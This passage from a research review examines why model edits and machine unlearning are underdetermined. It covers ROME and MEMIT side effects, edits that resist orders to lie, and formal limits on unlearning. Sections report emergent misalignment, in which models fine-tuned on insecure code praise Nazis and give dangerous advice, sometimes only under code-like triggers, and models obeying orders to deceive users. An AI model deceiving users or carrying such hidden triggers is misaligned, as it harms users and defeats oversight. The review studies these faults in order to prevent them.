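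Wang and colleagues also tested the formula directly by computing the L that would make the bound exact for STEREO. They got values between 0.0032 and 0.0035 for all five targets, but this close agreement depends on measuring the movement at one layer and taking κ from another. At the layer where they measured movement, they estimate κ as 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, and with the estimates from that layer, L varies by more than a factor of three. Their separate estimate of L from varied prompts, 0.174, can't be used to check these values because it uses a different layer and averaged activations, so the distances are not in the same units.

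### What carries over to language models

The argument requires an activation, a limit on how sharply outputs respond to it, and some overlap between concepts. None of these is specific to images, and Wang and colleagues suggest that similar trade-offs may arise in language models, though they did not test any. Such a test would require first deciding what counts as a concept appearing in a text, which is harder than recognizing a horse in a picture, and then measuring κ and L.

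The numbers don't transfer even between image models. The κ for "castle" rises from 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 to 0.72 in the later SDXL. In FLUX, which has a different architecture, the nearest substitute for κ was close to 1 even for airplanes and teapots, so it could not distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. ESD still caused selective damage in FLUX, keeping only 36% to 41% of neighboring concepts but at least 95% of unrelated ones. A developer removing dangerous biology from a language model should therefore expect to damage harmless biology knowledge first, but has no formula for predicting how much.

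### Disobeying orders to lie

A behavior can also share weights with legitimate uses of the same skill. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make chat models disobey orders to lie. In the basic version, they gave each model 25 simple questions, once with a request for a false answer and once with a request for the truth, and recorded how active each input to each weight matrix was. An input counts as specific to falsehood if it is more than about 2.7 times as active when the model is asked for a false answer as when it is asked for the truth. The method selects 4% of the weights in each matrix, favoring large weights on those inputs, and shrinks them, deletes them or reverses their sign. The specification consists only of a contrast between two sets of prompts and has no E.

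To test the edit, they ordered the models to deceive a user and counted how often each model's answers still matched its answers when asked plainly. They built a separate edit in the same way to counter orders to give sexist answers. The table gives percentages before and after each edit. The third column covers false statements that a user legitimately requested for a story, a role-play or a counterfactual. Harmless style requests include talking like a pirate or answering in rhyme.

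| Model | Honest when ordered to lie | Wrote requested false statements | Sexist when ordered to be | Followed harmless style requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 → 87.7 | 96.7 → 68.0 | 84.5 → 32.8 | 95.8 → 79.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4 → 90.8 | 88.0 → 78.0 | 15.5 → 3.4 | 87.5 → 91.7 |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.9 → 90.8 | 82.7 → 70.7 | 50.0 → 21.6 | 83.3 → 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7 → 94.4 | 80.7 → 72.7 | 67.2 → 15.5 | 87.5 → 66.7 |

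The edited models still wrote most of the false statements that users legitimately requested, and they refused fewer than 3% of these requests. In 20% to 31% of their replies, they corrected the false claim instead, for instance by having a character admit that it was wrong. Llama's compliance with role-play requests fell from 98% to 54%. The style results come from only 24 requests per model, so a single request changes the result by about four percentage points. The honesty edit also lowered scores on a general instruction-following test by 6.2 points on average. Human raters saw a smaller effect from the sexism edit than the automatic grader did. They found sexist content in 38% of the edited models' replies and 53% of the unedited models', but with so few ratings the difference could be due to chance.

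Two other results suggest that the models use some of the same weights for different kinds of orders. Edits built from requests for false answers in a fictional setting reduced lying by 22.2 points on average, compared with 13.5 for edits built from explicit orders to lie. Llama's sexism edit, which involved no prompts about lying, raised the model's honesty when it was ordered to lie from 37.9% to 74.7%.

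A different weight change might still stop the lying and spare the fiction. Every set of prompts that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues considered for the final honesty edits included requests for false answers in fiction, and the method treated those as behavior to suppress, so part of the damage followed from how the edit was specified. They propose adding more varied prompts to the set of behavior to keep. If that set included legitimate fiction and the loss persisted, the case that the two demands conflict in the weights themselves would be stronger.

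## Why many different weight changes produce the same correction

Even when a correction is possible, the specification almost never determines a unique weight change. According to *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, a key in the feed-forward layers of LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, has 14,336 entries, so each row of Δ has 14,336 unknowns. One edit gives each row one equation, which leaves 14,335 independent directions in which the row can change without affecting the edit. A batch of 1,000 edits with independent keys still leaves 13,336.

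Any two exact solutions differ by a matrix N with NK1 = 0, and adding any such N to one solution gives another. N has no effect on the edit keys, but it can have any effect at all on other keys. Let k′ be a key outside the span of the edit keys, and let k′⊥ be its component perpendicular to that span. If an exact solution Δ shifts the layer's output for k′ by s, and we would like it to shift by t, then

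Δ + (t − s)k′⊥ᵀ / ‖k′⊥‖²

is also an exact solution, and it shifts the output by t. In the two-input example, the shift for the key (0, 1) is b, which can be any number as long as a + 0.1b = 1.

The edit equations alone do not limit side effects, and success on the edited prompt is weak evidence that there are none. The second criterion in ROME and MEMIT selects a single weight change Δ, but a different sample of preserved keys would select a different one.

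Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about whole models in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. An edit supplies a target for one piece of text, and two models can both match that target yet give opposite answers to a question that the text doesn't contain. Ye and colleagues call this non-identifiability, a statistical term for what Hadamard's second condition rules out, and they distinguish two forms of it. In the first, different weights compute exactly the same function, as when someone reorders the units inside a layer along with the weights attached to them. In the second, different functions agree on everything specified but disagree elsewhere. Only the second form causes side effects, because the first leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

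### Editing a fact where it does not seem to be stored

One free choice is which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues chose where to edit using causal tracing, which involves obscuring a subject's name and restoring internal states. If a fact is stored in particular layers, we would expect edits to work best there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where tracing located each fact with where editing it worked. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, then used ROME to overwrite each one at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, its default, and over 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Yet tracing placed many of these facts well away from layer 6, for example in layers 1 to 3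 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect strength and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict edit success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures are less dramatic than they look, because edits nearly always worked outside the last layer. Most of the variance must therefore be the gap between that layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But they reached the same conclusion when they scored paraphrases and neighboring subjects, and when they used another dataset or GPT-2 XL. Tracing also explained at most another 3.2% of the variance across four editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it.

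They hypothesize that a transformer accumulates information about a subject over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They note that this is surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. Whatever the explanation, editing any one of at least eight matrices can produce the same correction, and each matrix has thousands of free directions per row. These edits need not generalize equally well, as the differences between layers in GPT-2 XL showed.

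Location can matter more when the goal is to remove something. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, studied which weights an unlearning method should be allowed to change. When they picked the weights with a standard pruning method, unlearning became much less effective as they froze more of the model. They then instead ranked weights by estimating how much changing each one would affect the forget set if the model had to stay good at the retain set. Selecting weights this way improved several unlearning methods. This is compatible with the result of Hase and colleagues, whom they cite, because the ranking estimates how changing a weight would affect performance on the forget and retain sets, while tracing measures where information about a fact passes through the network.

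### Facts that should change along with the edit

If the prime minister changes, so does the answer to "Who lives at 10 Downing Street?" Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. An edit to one prompt does not specify them. According to Ye and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found that editing methods generally struggle with ripple effects, and Zhong and colleagues (2023) found these methods unreliable on questions that combine an edited fact with another one.

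Grading an implied fact requires knowing what the right answer would be, which is often unclear for real facts. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* therefore builds a small world in which the right answer can be calculated. Its facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and cover ten relations in five dependent pairs. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation. The researchers generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from 100,000 such facts and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on it. The transformer memorized over 90% of the facts.

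The standard of comparison is an ideal Bayesian agent that has read the same corpus. It counts how often each answer has appeared. If an answer has appeared n times out of N, and there are m possible answers, the agent gives it the probability (n + 1)/(N + m). For a dependent fact, it averages over the possible causes:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school),

where the sum runs over schools. An edit counts as 1,000 new observations, or in a second version as just enough to make the new fact 95% probable. One edit changes where a woman named Grace Stone Coates studied. The agent then revises her likeliest occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited language model doesn't.

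The researchers edited the transformer by fine-tuning with a rank-one change to its feed-forward matrices. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the agent's, before and after an edit. The last column covers only edits after which the agent changed its answer about the dependent fact.

| Question | All edits | Edits with a changed consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96 → 100 | 90 → 100 |
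| Dependent fact, same subject | 93 → 76 | 97 → 1 |
| Same relation, another subject | 92 → 91 | 91 → 90 |
| Dependent relation, another subject | 92 → 92 | 98 → 98 |

By the usual measures, the edit is excellent, with perfect efficacy and almost no damage to other subjects, but it almost never carried over to a consequence of the edited fact. The right answer had changed and the model most likely kept the old one, so the fall from 97% to 1% probably doesn't mean that the edit damaged the model's knowledge of occupations.

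Some of this may be due to the model's size. It was too small to learn even what "and" and "not" mean in its corpus, and the researchers expect that a larger one might do better. They also tested only one editing method. But weights with the right consequences very probably exist, because the same network could have been trained on a corpus in which Coates had studied elsewhere and worked in politics. Those weights and the edited ones would both give the requested answer about her education, but the edited ones don't also place her in politics.

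### When the new answer appears in the wrong places

An edit can also cause wrong answers to related questions. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft. An edited model may then answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. They call this editing overfit, meaning that the model assigns too high a probability to the new answer on questions that merely involve the edited subject or relation. In GPT-J, the average probability of the new answer on such two-step questions rose from 0.27% to 41% after ROME edits.

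The EVOKE benchmark has two tests of recall and four of overfitting. Three of the overfitting tests use two-step questions, other questions about the edited subject ("When was Microsoft founded?"), and the same question about another subject ("Who is the founder of Amazon?"). The fourth puts the new fact before an unrelated question as a distraction. ROME and MEMIT also did badly on this test, though even the unedited GPT-J preferred the right answer only 65% of the time.

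The first two columns below show the percentage of cases in which GPT-J rated the new answer above the original one. The last three show the percentage in which it rated the correct answer above the new one. Zhang and colleagues propose adding LTI, which makes the edited model process the new fact as the unedited model would if the fact were in its prompt.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Two-step questions | Other questions, same subject | Same question, other subjects |
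|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.3 | 15.5 | 94.2 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.3 | 34.9 | 6.8 | 79.6 |
| ROME with LTI | 100.0 | 96.3 | 69.8 | 28.4 | 81.9 |
| MEMIT | 100.0 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 17.7 | 82.1 |
| MEMIT with LTI | 100.0 | 91.0 | 61.4 | 29.9 | 82.8 |

All four methods are nearly perfect on the edited prompt, but they range from 7% to 30% on other questions about the same subject. The last column, the usual test of locality, differs little between them and would not have revealed the problem.

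This pattern follows from how these methods write their equations. Questions about Microsoft's founder and its founding date have nearly the same key, as do questions about the UK's prime minister and its capital, so the edited layer returns nearly the same new value for both questions in each pair. If that value pushes the later layers toward "Steve Jobs" regardless of the question, no choice of the weight change Δ can prevent this. The choice of the value v does matter, because many values give the right answer on the edited prompt, but some do far more damage than others to the model's other knowledge of Microsoft.

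The two-step results look better when the model can reason. Ye and colleagues repeated the EVOKE tests on newer models, then asked the edited models the two-step questions as ordinary chat messages. ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B still preferred the new answer on 67% of other questions about the subject. But in chat, its two-step answers scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the edit, compared with 6.4 for the unedited model. Another language model graded the answers, and human raters largely agreed with it. About 57% of answers got full marks and 24% got none. In 81% of the correct answers, the model worked through the first step before the second.

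An editor doesn't have to write every consequence into the weights. A model that can recall the edited fact and combine it with others will derive many consequences itself. The 83-million-parameter model may have done so poorly because it couldn't do this. However, the chat tests covered only two-step questions, and it isn't clear that working step by step would help a model that answers "Steve Jobs" when asked for a date.

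### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

A specification can also leave open how widely a change in behavior applies. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that introduce a fault into a model. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they saw no such effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

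The effect is real but varies with the questions asked, the model and the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behavior, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, using a model trained on secure code as the control, but only two of twelve open models showed it in both training runs, and each of those had more than 200 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to superficial features of the training data. In its experiments, a difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

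The training examples asked only for insecure code, so a model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved well would also have fitted them. There is now good evidence that such narrow solutions exist. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on faulty answers in four fields. They then repeated the training with 5% additional harmless examples, choosing ones to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers without and with the extra examples.

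| Training data | In the trained field | On general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 51.6 → 52.8 | 4.0 → 0.3 |
| Bad legal advice | 22.7 → 21.7 | 25.3 → 0.8 |
| Bad medical advice | 51.7 → 52.4 | 19.8 → 1.5 |
| Bad security advice | 16.8 → 18.2 | 26.3 → 1.3 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern is the same in all four fields. The models learned the narrow fault equally well both times, and the general misbehavior nearly disappeared.

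Ordinary training tends to find the broad solution. Kaczér and colleagues cite an explanation by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that general misalignment takes a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment and is more stable. If so, a small weight change does not guarantee a small change in behavior. In the two-input example, too, the shortest exact edit disturbed the preserved keys about twice as much as ROME's longer one.

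Changing how the training proceeds helps in some cases. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps and looked for the last version that was no more misaligned than its secure-code control. In five of the seven runs that had shown the effect, that version had already learned at least 90% of the coding task, and in two of them it had learned all of it. In those two runs, training reached a narrow solution before it reached a broad one. After training on reckless medical advice, which is closer to the test questions, they found no safe version that had learned 90% of the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. They looked for a run that fitted the training data as well as the others but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful difference.

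How far the effects of training spread is at least partly predictable from the training examples and the model's existing representations together, though the examples alone do not determine it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the center of the training data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over twelve combinations of model and dataset. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, the rate of misalignment fell by about half.

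These experiments all install a fault, but Dubiński and colleagues also tried to remove one. They took GPT models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehave when told to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code data. Mixing in good examples from the start had a similar result. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time with a code-like template. Kaczér and colleagues also mixed in harmless data, so some of their narrow solutions may look narrow only because of the questions they tested.

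### Whether the request is to blame

One could object that many weight changes satisfy the developer's request because the request is vague, not because of a problem with the mathematics. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* gives examples. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, Obama could be Canadian, Trudeau could be American, or both could be from somewhere else. If it learns that the UK prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new fact doesn't determine where the prime minister lives instead. On this view, the editor isn't at fault for failing to find a single correct answer, because there isn't one. Philosophers have no agreed method for choosing among such possibilities, and even two rational readers can draw different conclusions from the same new fact if their background beliefs differ.

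This argument holds for those cases, but it doesn't cover most of the side effects that researchers have measured. Nobody who edits a model to change its answer about who founded Microsoft could want it to give "Steve Jobs" as the year the company was founded. In the artificial world with the Bayesian agent, every consequence had a calculated answer, and the editor still missed nearly all of the consequences that changed. In these cases, people know what they want but haven't put it into the specification.

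Ye and colleagues report a case that separates the two explanations more cleanly. MEMIT searches for a new value with a learning rate of 0.5 and caps the result, and most later methods have kept both settings. Ye and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01 and changed nothing else. The edits succeeded as before, but the new values now resembled the model's normal internal states. On every EVOKE measure they tested with Llama-3.1-8B, this version outperformed MEMIT combined with LTI, a method designed to reduce overfitting. The requested edit was the same both times, so the difference in side effects came from the learning rate, which most developers had copied without examining it.

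The objection suggests a remedy, which is to add requirements that the correction must meet. The extra examples used by Kaczér and colleagues can be seen as such requirements. But in a linear layer, each additional independent key removes one free direction from every row of the weight matrix, so in LLaMA-3-8B, 14,336 independent keys leave exactly one solution. Editors sample far more preserved keys than that, so changing some outputs again conflicts with keeping all the others.

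## Why the trained model does not determine the retrained one

In unlearning proper, a developer can't simply add requirements to the specification, because the required outputs are those of a retrained model that doesn't exist. The developer has to infer them from what is still available, which may be only the trained model and the examples to forget.

The trained model and the deletion request often provide too little information to determine the retrained model, because the same model and request can be consistent with different specifications. Describing the problem in terms of specifications is part of the inverse-problem reading. The papers themselves prove results about unlearning, in settings much simpler than a language model.

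### Two datasets behind one model

Radić and colleagues study forget-only unlearning, in which the unlearning method receives the trained model and the forget set but no retained data, training logs or saved gradients. One of their examples is a classifier that labels every number at or above some threshold as positive. Training puts the threshold at the smallest positive example, so the threshold is 3 whether the positive examples are 3 and 5 or 3 and 9. If the forget set contains only the example at 3, retraining without it would give a threshold of 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and forget set in both cases, so it cannot determine which threshold retraining would give.

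The median of a dataset likewise does not determine the median after some points are deleted. The datasets (−10, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 10) both have a median of 0, but deleting the two zeros leaves a median of −10 in one and 10 in the other.

Radić and colleagues define a shared-deletion example as N datasets that all contain the forget set and all produce the same trained model, but whose retrained models are at least Δ apart. A looser version allows the trained models to differ slightly.

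To prove a limit, they need a definition of success. They compare the unlearned model with the retrained one after running the unlearning method on the retrained model too, with nothing to forget, so that the method can add the same random noise to both. The two resulting distributions must be within ε of each other in Rényi divergence, a measure that is zero for identical distributions and infinite if one distribution produces outcomes that the other never does. A method that ignored its input and always returned the same model would pass this test. They therefore also require that, given an empty request, the method return something close to the model it received. Let u be the probability that it instead moves the model by more than some distance r, where r is less than Δ/2. If training involves no randomness, then

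ε ≥ log N + (1/γ) log(1 − u) and ε ≥ −log u − (1/γ) log(N/(N − 1)),

where γ = (α − 1)/α and α > 1 is the order of the divergence.

The method receives the same input in all N cases, so it has a single output distribution T. The regions of radius r around the retrained models don't overlap, and each target distribution puts at least 1 − u of its probability in its own region. To be within ε of a target, T must put at least e^(−ε)(1 − u)^(1/γ) of its probability in that target's region. These probabilities cannot sum to more than 1 over the N regions, and rearranging gives the bound with log N. Applying the same argument to the probability outside each region gives the other bound.

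For the thresholds 5 and 9 and α = 2, a method that moves a model by more than r only 1% of the time has an ε of at least 3.2, while a perfect match would have ε = 0. If the method always returns the model unchanged when there is nothing to forget, no finite ε is possible.

For support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, a single deletion is enough to rule out any fixed ε. Suppose two datasets both contain a positive point at (ρ, 0), and this point is the forget set. The first dataset also has a positive point at (ρ, ρ) and a negative one at (−ρ, −ρ), while the second has a positive point at (ρ, −ρ) and a negative one at (−ρ, ρ). Training on either dataset gives the weight vector (1/ρ, 0). Retraining after the deletion gives (1, 1)/(2ρ) for the first and (1, −1)/(2ρ) for the second. These vectors are 1/ρ apart, a distance that grows without limit as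 ρ shrinks. Radić and colleagues conclude that no forget-only method that is useful on empty requests can guarantee any fixed, finite ε for all datasets and deletions.

The unlimited distance overstates how differently the two classifiers behave, because it comes from the length of the weight vectors. Their directions are at right angles for every ρ, so the classifiers disagree on half the plane, which is still a serious difference.

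Radić and colleagues also show that shared-deletion examples exist for every learning method that minimizes the number of training errors over a class of classifiers with finite teaching dimension. The teaching dimension τ is the smallest number of labeled examples that is always enough to single out any one classifier in the class. In their construction, the forget set consists of τ + 1 copies of the examples that single out one classifier, and the retained set has at most τ examples, so training on both sets yields that classifier whatever the retained examples are. This construction is rather artificial because the request covers most of the dataset, whereas a typical privacy request covers very little of it.

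### What a model would have to store

A learner can avoid these limits by keeping more information. In the extreme case, it could store the whole dataset in its weights, and unlearning would then amount to retraining. Radić and colleagues ask how much information it has to keep. They measure this by the mutual information between the trained model and the dataset, which is the number of bits of information that one provides about the other.

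For thresholds, suppose the n training examples come from N possible positions (N no longer counts datasets). For the distribution of datasets that they analyze, the ordinary threshold carries log(N/n) bits of information about the data. A model that supports deletions of up to m examples, with m at most n/2, needs on the order of m log(N/n) bits. It needs more because someone could delete the smallest positive example, the smallest two, and so on up to m. Each request makes a different example the new threshold, and the model has to store all of these in advance. With a million positions, 1,000 examples and deletions of up to 100, an ordinary threshold carries about 10 bits, while exact unlearning needs about 1,000.

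Their result for ridge regression is closer to how real models work. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights. Suppose each example belongs to one category and has a label of +1 or −1. The fitted weight for a category is then the sum of its labels divided by λ plus the number of its examples. A category with one positive and one negative example gets a weight of 0, as does one with three of each. With λ = 1, deleting one positive example should change the weight to −1/2 in the small category and −1/6 in the large one. Both weights are 0 in the trained model, so the correct change can't be determined from them.

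In the category example, the missing information is only a count. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, build classifiers that deliberately store such information. A fixed function turns each input into a feature vector φ, and ridge regression maps the features to class scores. The fitted weights are (G + λI)⁻¹B, so the data affect the fit only through two sums, G = Σφφᵀ and B = Σφyᵀ, where y is the label vector. To forget some examples, the developer subtracts their terms from both sums and solves for the weights again. In that example, G holds the counts and B holds the label sums.

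The complete system also chooses λ using validation data and assigns its own labels to unlabeled images, and a deletion can change λ or these labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how much the deletion can change the scores and recheck only the choices that could change as a result. The result matched full retraining, up to rounding error, for all 2,400 deletion requests on three image datasets.

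This approach can lower accuracy and needs a lot of storage. With hand-designed features, which never depend on training images, the classifier reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With features from a large pretrained network it reached 98%, but the method then can't remove anything that the pretrained network learned from its own data. With 1,024 features, G has about a million entries, compared with about 10,000 weights in the classifier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this storage can't be reduced much for a single ridge fit, because handling every possible single deletion exactly takes on the order of d² stored numbers for d features. In an ordinary deep network the features change during training, so there are no fixed sums to subtract from.

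These results do not prove that forget-only unlearning must fail for a language model. The lower bounds apply to guarantees that cover every dataset and every request, and a large network memorizes far more about its training data than a threshold does. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use this memorized information, and have not worked out their bounds for modern architectures.

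Sometimes the trained model and the forget set are also enough to determine the retrained model. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) analyzes a case where the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other. The reason this helps is easy to see in linear regression. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular, the shortest weight vector that fits the data is a sum of contributions, one per example, so anyone who has an example can compute its contribution and subtract it.

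### How the order of training changes the result

Two developers may end up with different models even if they use the same data. Language models are trained in several stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on refusals of harmful requests. Yu and colleagues ask whether one unlearning procedure can work for models that went through the same stages in different orders. They consider local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set.

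Their theory concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. Training has two stages, A and B, and each stage fits its own data with a penalty for moving away from the weights that the previous stage produced. The orders AB and BA almost always give different weights. Gradient ascent then tries to unlearn a forget set of k examples, with inputs X and labels y, by increasing the squared error on them. Each step changes the weights θ to

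θ + (2η/k)Xᵀ(Xθ − y),

where η is the step size. Apply this step to both models and subtract one result from the other. The labels cancel, and the difference d between the two weight vectors becomes (I + M)d, where M = (2η/k)XᵀX. After t steps,

d_t = (I + M)ᵗ d₀.

M has no negative eigenvalues, so a step never shrinks the difference in any direction, and it increases the difference along the forget set's inputs. If each step increases the difference in some direction by 10%, 50 steps multiply it by about 117.

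Yu and colleagues turn this into a bound on behavior. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on m test inputs is at least

(σ²‖Pd₀‖² / 4m)(1 + ρ)²ᵗ.

Here P projects onto the span of the forget set's inputs, ρ is an average growth rate along those inputs, and σ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to those directions. The factors σ, ρ and ‖Pd₀‖ are all positive with probability one if the data come from continuous distributions and there are at least k test inputs. Once the difference exceeds four times the tolerance for retrain equivalence, at most one of the two models can be within tolerance of the same retrained model.

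The exponential growth makes the result look stronger than it is, because squared error has no upper limit and gradient ascent on it also drives a single model exponentially far from almost any fixed target. The finding that no step shrinks the difference is more useful because it holds from the start, when a careful developer would still be running the procedure. The theory also assumes that both models have the same retrained target, although the result of retraining in stages would also depend on their order.

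Yu and colleagues took five pretrained Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion weights and trained each in stages on four datasets, covering instructions, facts about fictitious authors, grade-school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in a fixed order and put the refusals first, second, third or last. Removing the refusal stage leaves the same training sequence in every case, so all four versions of a model have the same retrained target. They then tried to unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO, which uses the original model as a reference, and SimNPO, which does not.

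The table shows the results for gradient ascent after one pass through the refusal data. The middle columns give the drop in the average log probability of 21 refusal phrases, by when the model had learned to refuse. The last column gives the range across the four orders, in percentage points, of the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school math test.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last | Change on GSM8K |
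|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 | −8 to +39 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 | −14 to −2 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | +12 to +36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 | −55 to +2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 | −23 to +6 |

In four of the five models, the effect on mathematics differed by more than 20 points between orders, even though the developer would have run the same procedure on the same forget set. In some cases accuracy went up. All four versions should end up at the same retrained model, so a spread this wide means that most of them did not reach it, though the experiment doesn't show which came closest.

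Unlearning was slowest right after the model had learned the refusals, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, gradient ascent even made the refusal phrases more likely on average. The effect appears in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Both exceptions are with SimNPO on Qwen models, though Yu and colleagues mention only one. The effect may arise partly because a freshly trained model fits the refusals so well that little gradient is left. That can't be the whole explanation, because two versions of the same Llama model that started with nearly identical predictions still diverged during unlearning.

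Most of these results come from single runs because training each model in four orders takes a lot of compute. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds. Across seeds, the results for each order varied little in the first few steps and more later, so chance probably accounts for some of the final differences between orders. The results still depended on order when they changed the learning rate and its schedule.

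The order of training also affected what the model forgot. In a smaller experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, Yu and colleagues taught the model three responses to 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded ways of complying. They tried all six possible orders, then made the model unlearn one of the compliant wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, the other compliant wording also became less likely, and both ended up less likely than the refusal. In the other four orders, only the targeted wording became less likely.

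Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: using only gradients from the forget set, not depending on the training history, and achieving retrain equivalence. Their results don't cover methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, or certified unlearning, which comes with a formal guarantee.

With the training history, the developer would again have a single target, particularly if they had saved the weights after each stage. If the refusals were trained last, the weights saved just before that stage are the retrained model. Gradient ascent usually made the least progress in this case. If the refusals were trained first, the developer would have to repeat all the later stages, which is nearly the same as retraining.

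Trained networks lack a property that researchers who study data structures call history independence. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) explains that a data structure is history-independent if its contents in memory don't reveal the order of insertion.

### When the model already fits the retained data

When a network has more weights than it needs, a developer with access to the retained data cannot find the retrained model just by looking for weights that fit that data, because the original weights already do. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) study this case in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*.

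Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on two examples. The input (1, 0) should give 2 and the input (0, 1) should give 3, so training finds the weights (2, 3). If the second example is then deleted, the weights (2, 3) still fit the remaining example perfectly, but so does (2, b) for any b. The second weight is 3 only because of the deleted example, yet changing it would not reduce the error on the remaining one.

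If the model fits every training example exactly, and an exact fit minimizes the loss, the gradient is zero on both the forget set and the retain set. Block and colleagues prove that any update combining these gradients, even after rescaling them with a matrix, leaves the weights unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds. The theorem covers a single update from an exact fit. Real networks rarely fit their data exactly, and optimizers such as AdamW, which Block and colleagues used in their experiments, rescale small gradients. In practice, gradient ascent does move the weights, but the direction depends on the small errors that remain after training.

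Fitting the retained data isn't enough to define the target, so Block and colleagues define the unlearned model as the one with the lowest complexity R(θ) among all models that minimize the loss on the retain set. If R is the length of the weight vector, the target in the example is (2, 0).

Solving this problem from scratch would take as much computation as retraining, so the method starts from the original weights θ and computes a change Δ. To first order, Δ leaves the model's output on a retained input x unchanged if it is perpendicular to the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, ∇f(θ, x). The method minimizes the complexity of θ + Δ plus a penalty that keeps Δ small enough for the approximation to hold, subject to this condition on every retained input. The condition is similar to the requirement ΔK0 = 0 in editing, because for a single linear layer the gradient for each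 output is the key.

For a linear model, the approximation is exact. The shortest weight vector that fits the retained data lies in the span of the retained inputs. The original weights differ from it only by a component perpendicular to that span, so removing this component (the 3 in the example) gives the target exactly.

The guarantees are weaker beyond linear models. For networks that stack several linear layers, Block and colleagues show that minimizing complexity under the approximate condition alone can produce a network that outputs zero for every input and so no longer fits the retained data. They fix this by allowing changes only to the first layer. For two-layer networks with a nonlinear activation, they measure complexity by the number of active neurons and find a network that fits n retained examples with at most n active neurons. That network may not be the smallest one that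 fits, so it may not meet their own definition of the target.

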